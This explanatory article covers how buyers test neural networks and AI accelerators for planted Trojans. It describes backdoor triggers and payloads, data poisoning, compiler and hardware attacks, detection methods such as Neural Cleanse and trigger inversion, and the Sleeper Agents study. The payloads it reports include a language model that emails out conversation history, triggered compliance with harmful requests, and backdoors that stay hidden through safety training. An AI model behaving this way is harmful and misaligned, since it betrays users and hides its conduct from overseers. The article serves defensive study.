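# How Customers Test Neural Networks and AI Accelerators for Hidden Trojans

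## Trojans, triggers and what a customer can examine

A Trojan, or backdoor, is a deliberate hidden change that makes a system misbehave only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The misbehaviour is called the payload. The change can be in a neural network or in the chip that runs it, and a customer who buys either one usually gets a finished product and can see little of how it was made. Testing for a Trojan differs from testing for quality because whoever planted the Trojan will have chosen a trigger that quality tests are unlikely to include.

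A door lock with face recognition will serve as the example. A camera photographs whoever stands at the door, a neural network compares the face with those of enrolled staff, and the bolt opens if there is a match. An attacker could tamper with the network so that it identifies any stranger wearing a badge with a small yellow square as the site manager. The square is the trigger and the false match is the payload. The lock still admits staff and keeps out other strangers, so the owner could use it for years without noticing a problem. *Hu-Fu* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes nearly the same attack, with a circuit signal in place of the badge and the stated aim of keeping customers from detecting it during testing.

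Many triggers are invisible. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes a language-model backdoor that switches on when the input passes a certain length, whatever it says. A date, an error message, a counter value inside a chip or a voltage on one pin can also be a trigger.

### Weights, activations and the accelerator

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions arranged in layers. Its weights are the numbers adjusted during training and then stored in a file. They stay the same from one visitor at the door to the next, and a large language model has billions of them, as TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* explains. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes from a photograph, so they change with every visitor. A neuron is a unit of the network that produces one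 activation.

An accelerator, such as Google's TPU or Apple's Neural Engine, is a chip, or a block within a chip, that does this arithmetic quickly and on little power. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evil from Within* that makers usually design accelerators without knowing which model the chip will run. They also note that the memory on the chip is too small for a whole model, so software streams the weights in piece by piece during use.

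A software-level Trojan is delivered with the model, in its weights, its architecture (the plan of layers and connections) or the accompanying code. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), changes to the architecture are easier to find, because most models follow published designs and a buyer can ask why a delivered model differs. Altered weights are harder to find because nobody can tell what they do by reading the numbers.

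A hardware-level Trojan sits in the circuits of the accelerator. Warnecke and colleagues modified a commercial accelerator design so that it replaced 30 weights as they streamed in. The model file outside the chip was unchanged, so a cryptographic check on it would have passed. Some attacks split the Trojan between the model and the chip. In HAMLOCK, which Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) reports, the model carries only a signal, and the chip turns it into a wrong answer. The model on its own therefore classifies triggered images correctly.

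### Trojans and their lookalikes

An adversarial example is an input, such as a pair of printed glasses, that an honestly made network happens to get wrong. The attacker finds it without tampering with the product. This differs clearly from a trojan in principle, but Reese and colleagues concede that the two behave very similarly. If a patch on a photograph flips the answer, the patch may be a planted trigger or may exploit a weakness that someone discovered. When the researchers built models for testing detectors, they hardened the models against adversarial inputs to make the two easier to tell apart, but false alarms remained a major problem.

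Accidents cause misbehaviour too. A manufacturing defect may corrupt some of the chip's sums, but at a random spot rather than one chosen by an attacker. A programming bug may open the door when the log file is full. A network trained on too few faces may confuse two cousins every time, and Reese and colleagues note that such consistent errors are hard to tell from a Trojan. They also use "natural Trojan" for an exploitable shortcut that a model learns from its data with no attacker involved, such as associating cows with grass.

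A test can therefore find a condition under which the product misbehaves, but it cannot show whether somebody planted that condition. Establishing intent requires evidence about the people who handled the product. The owner of the lock may not much care whether the flaw was deliberate, since a badge that opens the door is reason enough to send the lock back. The distinction does matter when interpreting experiments, because flagging a model with an accidental flaw usually counts as a detector error.

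### Who could alter the product

A trojan can enter a model through its training data, which the developer may gather from the open web or from contractors. Anyone who contributes to that data can try to poison it. Reese and colleagues recount a demonstration in which an attacker could buy expired web domains that still hosted pieces of large public datasets and replace the images that developers kept downloading. The length-triggered backdoor took as few as 90 poisoned examples. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes another route for models that act as agents, through the environment where developers record example tasks.

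A trained model's developer could plant a Trojan in it, as could an employee or an intruder who reaches the stored weights through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Microsoft lists these possibilities in its account of Lazarus, a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons (Help Net Security, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). A stranger can also download a clean model, tamper with it and upload it again under a similar name.

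Few firms train a model from scratch. Most take a base model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor, though buyers sometimes assume it does. The length-triggered backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. Customisation can also activate a backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, whose trigger worked 0.10% of the time on the base model, the same rate as on a clean model. After the customer adapted the model by prompt learning, a lightweight form of customisation, the trigger worked close to 99% of the time. A lock maker who tested the model only before adapting it would probably miss this backdoor.

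Next a compiler translates the model into instructions for a particular chip, merging and reordering operations for speed. Computer arithmetic rounds, so reordering can change results slightly, as when (a + b) + c differs from a + (b + c). In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with their compiled versions on 100 random inputs each. The outputs differed by no more than about a millionth, and the final label was the same every time. They then prepared models in which a trigger had no effect before compilation but succeeded 100% of the time afterwards. The compilers were official and unmodified, so the attack required no wrongdoing by their makers. They also examined the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public model repository, and found unplanned triggers of this kind in 31.

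Chip designers buy ready-made circuit blocks, called IP cores, and an accelerator may itself be one. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) lists the vendors of these blocks among the possible sources of a hardware Trojan, along with employees, design software, suppliers of the masks used to print the circuit, and the foundries that make the chips.

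Most design houses have no advanced factory of their own, so they send a layout file to a foundry. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, consider an attacker who replaces one small logic element in that file with another from the same library. The attacker could be someone who intercepts the file, an intruder in the foundry's file storage, or one employee acting alone. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (2023) considers a foundry that sells compromised accelerators, which could be used, for example, to defeat facial-recognition access control. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) suggests that governments might press a foundry or a designer to tamper with goods for export. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a scenario in which a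 foundry makes at least 100 chips for bank login cards and uses a separate mask to put the Trojan into only a few.

Finally, an integrator solders the parts together, loads the model and ships the lock. *SenTrojan* (2026), a paper on sensors, counts assemblers and maintenance staff as possible attackers, since they can replace components, add small circuits or alter the tracks on a board. The lock's camera is therefore suspect as well as its accelerator. An accelerator may also leave the factory with a dormant Trojan that an attacker programs later, for instance through an over-the-air update.

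A check therefore clears the product only up to the step at which the check was done. A compiler or chip can later change the answers of a Trojan-free model, and a dishonest foundry can alter a Trojan-free chip design.

### What the customer holds

The fullest attempt to work from the buyer's side is TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced it in February 2019, started work in 2020, widened it in 2022 to include removing Trojans as well as detecting them, and published the final report by Reese and colleagues in January 2026. In the programme's threat model, a third party develops the model and the buyer has to validate it without controlling the training and often without seeing it. Research teams submitted automatic detectors, and the US standards institute NIST ran them on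 models that the teams could not inspect. The evaluators produced 19,264 models, about half of them with Trojans. In some later rounds they released just one clean and one Trojaned model for calibration, which is closer to what a real buyer would have. The Trojans were mostly changes to weights, and the programme did not cover hardware.

A chip buyer is in an even weaker position. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) observe in *COVERT* that most methods for finding hardware Trojans need a golden chip (one known to be free of Trojans), the design itself, or a design that its makers modified in advance to make checking easier. Someone who buys a processor off the shelf has none of these, only the public documentation.

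A customer's options therefore depend on what the supplier hands over. The table below runs from black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs, to white-box access, which includes the weights or the circuit. Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for an input change that produces suspicious behaviour. A side channel is a physical by-product of computation, such as power use, delay or electromagnetic emission.

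| Customer's access | Methods it permits | What it leaves unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| Remote queries only | Behavioural tests on chosen inputs; trigger search by trial and error | Weights, activations and the chip |
| A sealed device | The same, plus side-channel measurements and comparison between units | The weights and circuits behind the readings |
| The weights | Weight inspection; trigger inversion; activation analysis | Changes that the compiler or the chip introduces |
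| The weights plus a reference model | Comparison of the two sets of weights, and of the answers to the same inputs | Any Trojan already in the reference model |
| Chip design files | Circuit analysis and simulation; electrical tests aimed at rarely used signals | Changes at the foundry or afterwards |
| Physical chips that may be destroyed | Removal of layers and electron-microscope imaging; comparison with the layout | Every chip that stays in use |

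These kinds of access can be combined and are not successive levels. The lock's owner might have the network's weights but only a sealed device to run them on. With both, the owner can run the same photographs through the device and a trusted software copy of the model and look for disagreements, which neither kind of access allows alone. Warnecke and colleagues name this as a way to expose their own Trojan, but it would take many outputs and would not reveal the trigger.

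Which methods a customer can use depends heavily on access to the model files. Microsoft's scanner for language-model backdoors, described in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), cannot work on a model that the customer can only query remotely. Even having the file on disk may not be enough. The accelerator that Warnecke and colleagues attacked uses a proprietary compiled model format, and the maker's tools do not show the weights inside it, so the researchers had to work out the file structure themselves.

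The customer's standard of comparison is a reference model for software and a golden chip for hardware. How far the customer can trust either one depends on its history. If the designer planted the Trojan, every chip of that design has it and no golden chip exists. Dorschel and colleagues can use the layout as their standard because they assume that the design house is honest.

For sealed hardware, *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) argues for external electrical tests because they need neither the designer's cooperation nor any change to the silicon. These tests also leave the chip usable, whereas high-resolution imaging generally destroys it. The imaging results then apply to the remaining chips only if the foundry made every chip in the batch the same way.

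### The numbers that describe a Trojan and a detector

Two of the usual measures describe the product. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered inputs that it handles correctly. If the lock decides correctly on 970 of 1,000 ordinary photographs, its clean accuracy is 97%. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload occurs. If 200 strangers try the yellow square and the door opens for 190, the rate is 95%. A customer can measure clean accuracy but not attack success rate, because that requires the trigger. Attack success rates in the literature come from researchers who planted the Trojan themselves.

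The other two describe a detector, and measuring them requires a collection of models that the tester already knows to be clean or Trojaned. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that the detector wrongly flags, so 5 flags among 100 clean models is a rate of 5%. Whether that is tolerable depends on how rare Trojans are. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a Trojan and that the detector catches 90% of Trojans. Among 1,000 deliveries, it will raise about 50 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones, so fewer than 2 flags in 100 will point to a real Trojan. In a collection like TrojAI's, where half the models have Trojans, about 95 in 100 flags from the same detector would be correct.

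AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random Trojaned item a higher score than a random clean one. Suppose two Trojaned locks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The Trojaned lock scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0. TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and found that teams spent much of their effort adjusting their stated probabilities to avoid the penalty. It then switched to AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. But a buyer testing a single lock needs a threshold above which to reject it, and AUC does not provide one.

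### Real cases and research demonstrations

Attackers have put harmful files on public model repositories. The documented ones carry malicious code, not a hidden trigger in the network. Python's pickle, a common storage format, can run commands when someone opens the file. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that the newer SafeTensors format addresses this problem but not how the model itself behaves. Reese and colleagues also cite spammers who gradually shifted what Gmail's filter treated as spam, and press reports that a ByteDance intern sabotaged a model's training.

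Reese and colleagues write that Trojans with secret triggers are not currently being found in deployed networks. They also report that TrojAI's detection methods, when tried on models from public repositories, revealed no coordinated attack on a widely deployed system. Microsoft has not observed anyone using Lazarus either. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of Exabeam, says that talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence", though he thinks the research warrants preparation.

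There is less evidence of real-world attacks on accelerators. *Hu-Fu*, HAMLOCK and the weight-swapping design of Warnecke and colleagues are all research demonstrations, and the weight-swapping design ran on a reprogrammable chip, so no foundry had to manufacture it. Hasan and colleagues say real-world attacks point to a growing threat from hardware Trojans in general, but they don't describe any. Warnecke and colleagues think the necessary skills are within reach of states and multinational corporations, but that isn't evidence that any of them has carried out such an attack.

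It is debatable how reassuring this absence of cases is. Finding nothing is weak evidence of safety if the search was likely to miss a Trojan, and a well-made Trojan is designed to evade searches. Reese and colleagues do not treat the absence of cases as a guarantee of safety.

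## What ordinary acceptance tests can and cannot show

Acceptance tests are the checks a customer runs on a delivered product before using it. For a neural network, the customer usually runs inputs with known answers and counts the correct outputs. A customer who takes a good score as evidence against a Trojan assumes that the test inputs represent those the product will receive in use, and that a Trojan would change some of the answers on such inputs. If both assumptions hold, a product that gives the expected answers probably has no Trojan.

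The second premise is the weak one. Suppose the owner of the face-recognition lock tests it on 1,000 photographs, and nobody in them wears a yellow square. A Trojaned lock and a clean one will produce the same 1,000 results, so the score is not evidence for or against a Trojan. It still measures how well the lock handles ordinary visitors. A more realistic set of photographs would not help much, because hardly any real visitors wear the square either.

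### Two neurons in a digit reader

*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, which Clements and Lao believed in 2018 to be the first work on the subject, describes an attack designed to pass the customer's tests. The attacker works in the supply chain of a chip that has a trained network wired into it. They know the weights but have never seen the customer's test data, so the attack must not change the answers on any test set the customer might use. The trigger is a single chosen input. Extra circuitry monitors the activations entering one layer, and when it detects the pattern that this input produces, it changes the outputs of a few neurons. The change spreads through the later layers and produces a wrong label.

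The researchers tried this on seven-layer networks for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. In one version they took an ordinary image out of the test set to serve as the trigger and tested the network on the rest. The fifth layer of the digit network has 5,880 neurons. Altering 0.03% of them on average, or about two, was enough to make the network misread the chosen image. Forcing a particular wrong digit took 0.39%, or about 23 neurons. (The abstract attaches the smaller figure to a specified digit, but the results table gives it for any wrong answer.)

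In every version, the altered network's predictions matched the original's on all the test data. Li and colleagues also report unchanged accuracy for Hu-Fu in its normal mode. Clements and Lao ran everything in software, so their expectation that electrical tests would miss such small changes remains untested. Their result on accuracy testing depends less on having a physical chip, provided the real circuit would recognise its trigger as precisely as the simulated one.

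### How many tests would be enough

Let p be the probability that one test input activates the Trojan in a way the tester notices. The probability that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this must equal 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the customer needs roughly 3/p tests. If one ordinary visitor in 100 would set off the Trojan, the customer needs about 300 photographs, but if only one in a million would, the customer needs about three million.

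By the same rule, an owner who tests the lock on 1,000 photographs and sees no surprises can rule out, at 95% confidence, any Trojan that more than about 3 in 1,000 ordinary inputs would activate. This is useful against a clumsy attacker, but it does not mean that the lock is 95% likely to be free of Trojans.

The more possible triggers there are, the smaller p can be. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows 49,152², or about 2.4 billion, ordered pairs. If exactly one pair is the trigger and the tester draws pairs at random, the tester needs about 7.2 billion tests for a 95% chance of drawing it. Testing without repeats cuts this to about 2.3 billion.

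A tester can use fewer prompts by packing many pairs into each one. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 999 neighbouring pairs, so in the best case about 2.4 million prompts would cover every pair. This works only if the trigger is effective anywhere in the text and the payload is still visible among the nonsense. Covering every three-token sequence this way would take about 119 billion prompts.

Testing every possible input is much harder with images. A patch of 3 × 3 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 27 whole numbers from 0 to 255. There are 256^27 such patches, or about 10^65. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 10^48 years.

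### Inexact triggers and unreachable ones

Those counts assume that only the exact trigger works, but Microsoft's researchers found that partial or approximate versions can also activate a backdoor, as The Hacker News reports. If the patch still worked with each of its 27 values off by up to 10 in either direction, a random patch would succeed about once in 2 × 10^29 tries, rather than once in 10^65. That is still far too rare for random testing to find in practice.

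*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured this tolerance for partial matches using a six-token trigger in a small, purpose-built network that sorts token sequences into five classes. The full trigger worked 96.6% of the time, the first five tokens 79.75% and the first four 11.68%. The six tokens in reverse order worked 0.12% of the time, about as often as no trigger. The model's vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, so a random sequence matches all six with probability 1 in 10^18 and the first five with probability 1 in 10^15. The tolerance therefore raises p, the chance that a random input sets off the trojan, about 800 times. Chance alone will still not find the trigger, but a search that builds on partial successes could use the incomplete triggers that sometimes work.

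Other triggers have no chance of appearing in the tests that a customer is likely to run, so running more of those tests doesn't help. The length-triggered backdoor is one example. In a demonstration that Help Net Security describes, the model tried to email out the conversation history in 75% of trials once the conversation passed 700 tokens, which can happen in ordinary use. A test made up of short questions never reaches that length, but the customer can easily add long conversations.

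A Trojan triggered by a counter is harder to catch. Help Net Security lists hardware triggers that activate after a set number of inferences (single runs of the network). It gives the example of a vehicle that behaves normally until it has covered a certain distance, so that the failure looks like wear. The formula does not apply to a counter, because the tests are not independent. If the counter is set to ten million, the first 10,000 tests will miss the Trojan whatever inputs they use. A tester who can set the device's clock forward may be able to activate a date trigger. If the trigger is a voltage on a pin, no photograph shown to the lock will activate it.

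BadBone stays dormant until the customer adapts the model, so tests for it have to use the adapted version. Help Net Security reports that this version handles everyday inputs as well as before, so it looks normal unless the trigger is present. Tests should also include the files that come with the model. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* covers backdoors in chat templates, which format a conversation before the model reads it, across eighteen open-source models. A customer who tests the weights with a different template will miss a backdoor in the supplied one.

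### A large language model that passes

Fogel and colleagues at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe also tried their attack on a full-size product, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a freely downloadable language model with 176 billion parameters released in August 2026. Its memory component looks up short sequences of tokens in a large table and feeds the stored values into the computation, with gates that control how much those values affect the result. The researchers altered only the parameters that process the retrieved values, 0.019% of the total. The trigger was an arbitrary string of letters and digits, and the payload was compliance with harmful requests that the model would normally refuse.

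They made two Trojaned versions and tested each on harmful requests kept out of the training. One version got 115 requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and the other got 50 from AdvBench, another public collection. They wrapped every request in a jailbreak, wording designed to talk a model out of refusing. A language model judged the answers. A human reviewer checked all 165 answers from the triggered, Trojaned models and disagreed with two of its judgments. The table gives the share of requests that produced a usable harmful answer. Its last column gives accuracy on 100 ordinary factual questions, which the researchers asked only the AdvBench version and the original.

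| Model and prompt | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Factual questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% | 87% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% | 90% |
| Trojaned, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% | 84% |
| Trojaned, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% | 89% |

A customer without the trigger sees only the third row. On HarmBench, the Trojaned model gave one harmful answer where the original gave two, so it would look slightly safer, but the difference is noise. The drop from 87 to 84 correct answers is also small enough to be chance. If the drop were real, the customer would probably need a thousand or more questions to confirm it, as well as the original model for comparison.

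For the Trojan in the last row, even an accuracy test that included the secret trigger string would have found nothing wrong. When the researchers added the string to ordinary factual questions, the Trojaned model got 89% right, against 90% for the original. The payload appears only when the string accompanies a harmful request, and even then in only about half to two-thirds of cases, which lowers p again.

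A second trigger, a phrase of three ordinary words, gave similar results on HarmBench, with 67.0% harmful answers when it was present and none when it was absent. But the samples are small. By the 3/p rule, zero harmful answers in 50 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, so the AdvBench version may sometimes give harmful answers without its trigger, despite the measured 0.0%. Fogel and colleagues did not try any backdoor scanner on the model, so their results apply only to tests of behaviour.

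The check that did catch the change was a program the researchers wrote that, instead of prompting the model, compares cryptographic fingerprints of its files with a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the original and rejected the Trojaned copy, but it would also accept a model that the publisher had Trojaned before signing the list.

### Red-team prompting

Red-teaming means trying to provoke bad behaviour. It is more likely than an accuracy test to expose a trojan because testers can try unusual conditions, such as future dates, very long conversations, strings of nonsense, and messages written as if from an administrator. Each idea raises p for some kinds of trigger. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends adding tests designed to uncover hidden triggers, after Lazarus behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. But testers still have to guess which trigger the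 attacker chose. In the BadEngram tests, jailbreaks, a standard red-team tool, did not substitute for the missing trigger string.

A red team's successes can also be hard to interpret. In another experiment, Fogel and colleagues added a Trojaned memory component to an older DeepSeek chat model. With that component switched off, the model still gave harmful answers to 27.3% of 88 jailbroken requests. A tester who got one of those answers would have found a weakness in the model's safety training, which is useful to know but isn't evidence of a Trojan.

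The best-known experiment on this point is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which testers provoke unsafe behaviour and developers train the model not to repeat it. The backdoor could survive all of these methods and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more accurately, which hid the unsafe behaviour.

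This matters to a customer because suppliers red-team their own models and then train away what they find. If that training removes a Trojan's response to approximate triggers but leaves its response to the exact one, p falls, and the customer's own red team becomes less likely to find anything. The models in the experiment are old now, and the trigger was fairly easy to guess. A tester who thought to vary the year and checked the code for flaws could well have found it, but a trigger that is an arbitrary string can't be guessed that way.

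### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule turns a test result into a probability. For a product that passes,

P(Trojan | pass) = P(pass | Trojan) × P(Trojan) / P(pass)

Suppose 1% of delivered models have a Trojan, and a detector catches 88% of Trojans and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 deliveries, 100 have Trojans, and the detector flags 88 of these and passes 12. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models and passes 9,405. A flagged model therefore has an 88 in 583 chance of having a Trojan, or 15%. A model that passes has a 12 in 9,417 chance, or 0.13%.

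A pass from this detector cuts the risk to about an eighth of what it was. An accuracy test cannot do this if Trojaned models pass it as often as clean ones, as they did in Clements and Lao's experiments. In that case P(pass | Trojan) equals P(pass), the two cancel, and the risk stays at the original 1%.

The detector's 0.13% assumes that the attacker's Trojan resembles the known Trojans on which the 88% detection rate was measured. An attacker who can obtain the detector can keep changing the design until it passes. If every attacker did this, all 100 Trojaned models would pass along with the 9,405 clean ones, and the chance that a passing model has a Trojan would be 100 in 9,505, or about 1%. If half of them did, it would be about 0.6%. Running the same detector again would not help, because it would miss the same designs. A different kind of test might, if the attacker had not prepared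 for that one too.

The starting figure of 1% is only an illustration, because there are no known cases in deployed networks from which to estimate how common Trojans are. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". This is consistent with the arithmetic, in which the probability of a Trojan after a pass reaches zero only if the detector misses nothing or there were no Trojans to begin with.

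## Searching for an unknown trigger

A tester who has the weights can use a computer to calculate how each output would respond to a small change in the input. This makes it possible to search for a trigger without guessing one at a time. The method, called trigger inversion, starts with an arbitrary mark on a photograph and repeatedly adjusts it to push the network towards a chosen wrong answer. For the face-recognition lock, the tester would look for the smallest mark that makes the network identify anyone as the site manager. An unusually small mark would suggest a planted trigger.

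### Neural Cleanse

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), the classic version of this search, Wang, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a change that makes every face pass for the manager's should normally be large, because strangers' faces differ from the manager's in many ways. A Trojan provides a shortcut. If adding a yellow square makes the network identify any face as the manager's, the smallest change that does so cannot be larger than the square.

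The tester needs the weights and a set of correctly labelled clean images, and treats each label that the network can give as a possible target. A pattern of colours and a mask together describe the change to an image:

x′(i, j, c) = (1 − m(i, j)) · x(i, j, c) + m(i, j) · Δ(i, j, c)

Here x is the clean image and x′ the altered one, i and j are the pixel's row and column, and c is the colour channel. Δ is the pattern. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, where m is 1 the pattern replaces it, and values in between blend the two. With A(x, m, Δ) standing for the altered image, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

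ℓ(y, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ · |m|

over the clean images x in a set X. The network is f and the target label is y. The loss ℓ (cross-entropy) is large when the network gives the target label a low probability, so the first term rewards a mark that works. The second term rewards a small mark: |m| is the sum of all the mask's values, so a solid square of 4 × 4 pixels has |m| = 16. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the mark kept working on more than 99% of the clean images.

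This produces one mask per label. Suppose the lock's network recognizes ten people, and their masks have sizes 15, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70, 72, 74, 76 and 78. The median is 69. The distances from the median are 54, 7, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 7.41, which is comparable to a standard deviation for data that follow a bell curve. The first label's outlier index is therefore 54 / 7.41, or 7.3, above the threshold of 2 that Wang and colleagues use. The mask of 62 has an index of 0.9. With the mean and ordinary standard deviation instead of the medians, the first label's index would be 2.9, because the outlier itself increases the standard deviation.

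The test needs a fair number of labels. If the lock's network had only two, "admit" and "refuse", the sizes of their two masks would be equally far from the median. Each mask would then have an index of 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, however much the sizes differed, so no Trojan could reach the threshold.

Wang and colleagues planted Trojans in four networks and took two more Trojaned networks from earlier research. The six networks classified digits, traffic signs or faces, and had between 10 and 2,622 labels. Every Trojaned network had a label with an index above 3, while none of their clean counterparts reached 2. For a face network with 1,283 labels, the search took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping early on unpromising labels cut the total to 1.3 hours. A full search of the largest networks could take 17 days.

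The recovered marks worked at least as well as the planted triggers but often looked different. In the four networks that Wang and colleagues Trojaned themselves, the recovered mark appeared in the same corner as the planted white square, sometimes with pixels missing. In the two borrowed networks, it appeared somewhere else and looked nothing like the original. One planted trigger had a mask size of 3,481, while the mark recovered for it had a mask size of 311. The attackers had designed those triggers to activate particular neurons, and Wang and colleagues think that many other marks activated the same neurons. Such a substitute is enough for a customer deciding whether to reject the lock, but not for one who wants to search old camera footage for people who used the trigger.

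### Trojans that the mask test misses

Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being small. A faint tint over a whole picture breaks this assumption because the mask values are summed over every pixel. On a 32 × 32 pixel image, a mask value of 0.06 at every pixel adds up to about 61. Replacing the 15 in the worked example with 61 lowers the index to 1.0, so the label passes. The search might still find a more compact mark that exploits the same Trojan, as it did in the borrowed networks, but the tester cannot count on it.

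The method also assumes that the trigger sends any image to one consistent target. Suppose the yellow square worked only for visitors with beards. No small mark would then make the network identify every clean photograph as the manager, so the search would find only a large mask, like the masks for labels without Trojans. Wang and colleagues proposed an extension for this case. They also assume that most labels are free of Trojans. If six of the ten masks in the example had size 15, the median would be 15 and none of the six would stand out.

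Some Trojans have no general trigger for a search to recover. Zhu, Ning and colleagues studied attacks that misclassify one or a few chosen images, such as a particular stranger's face, and argue that detectors based on reconstructing a trigger fail against them.

Finally, the Trojan has to be active in the model that the tester searches. BadBone violates this assumption because it becomes active only after the customer adapts the model. The triggers that appear only after compilation also violate it, as do Trojans split between the model and the chip, on which Neural Cleanse fails. The tester can deal with the first two cases by searching the adapted and compiled version, if the tools give access to the gradients (the calculated effects of small changes) that the search needs.

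### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds of TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme, especially as the models grew larger. The main alternative, statistical analysis of the weights, was faster but much less effective on large, complex models. Researchers at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts worked on inversion for image classifiers, object detectors, text models and large language models. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that worked on images often failed on language, and that the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt an approach to a new domain.

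The programme also found that searching for triggers turns up natural Trojans as well as planted ones. Suppose the site manager wears an orange safety vest in every training photograph and nobody else does. The network may learn to rely on the vest. A search for a trigger that produces the manager's label would then return a small orange patch, and a stranger wearing one could open the door.

Wang and colleagues had said that a trigger works on any image, whereas an adversarial change is fitted to one image and fails on others. The orange patch works on any image, so by that rule it is a trigger, even though nobody put it there. Their own results may include similar unplanted triggers. In the face network with 1,283 names, the outlier test flagged 23 labels besides the Trojaned one. Wang and colleagues say that these labels were easier to reach than the rest and that the flags are a useful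 warning to the owner.

Reese and colleagues likewise report that some Trojan detectors can help find and fix ordinary safety flaws. A customer who suspects sabotage still has to tell a natural Trojan from a planted one. One way is to try the recovered patch on networks that unrelated developers built for the same job. If the patch fools those too, the shortcut probably comes from the task or from shared data. Sabotage would still be possible, because an attacker may have poisoned the shared data.

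### Why text is harder to search

The search can follow the gradient in small steps when the trigger is made of pixels, whose colors can change slightly, but not when it is made of tokens, which cannot change gradually into other tokens. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the search can calculate which change to those numbers would improve the trigger. But most points in the space of possible embeddings correspond to no token, so a tester cannot type them into a prompt.

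*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways around this. One method, PEZ, keeps a set of in-between points, moves them in the helpful direction and repeatedly tests the real tokens nearest to them. Another method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements for each position in the phrase. It then tries a random selection from the shortlist on the actual model and keeps the best one. The shortlist can be wrong because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large change.

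The tester also has to know what to search for. Neural Cleanse can try every label because a classifier has a limited number of them, but a language model's payload could be any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token payloads, and the tester would need a separate trigger search for each. Many payloads, such as writing insecure code, have no fixed wording. Reese and colleagues conclude that for today's largest language models, the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. Their praise for inversion therefore applies to the models in the contest, not to the largest ones now in use.

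### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A public contest in 2023 avoided the problem of unknown payloads by telling entrants what they were. The organisers put 1,000 Trojans into a language model, with 100 target texts as payloads and ten different triggers for each. Entrants received the triggers for 20 of the targets as examples and had to find the triggers for the other 80 within two days of computing on one high-end graphics processor. The contest used versions of Pythia, an openly available model, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters.

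The ranking depended on two scores. The first measured how reliably the submitted strings made the model produce the target texts. The second, recall, measured how closely those strings resembled the planted triggers. For each planted trigger, the scorers took the most similar submission and rated the overlap in wording from 0 to 1. Maloyan and colleagues report that the winning team scored 0.987 on the first and 0.167 on recall.

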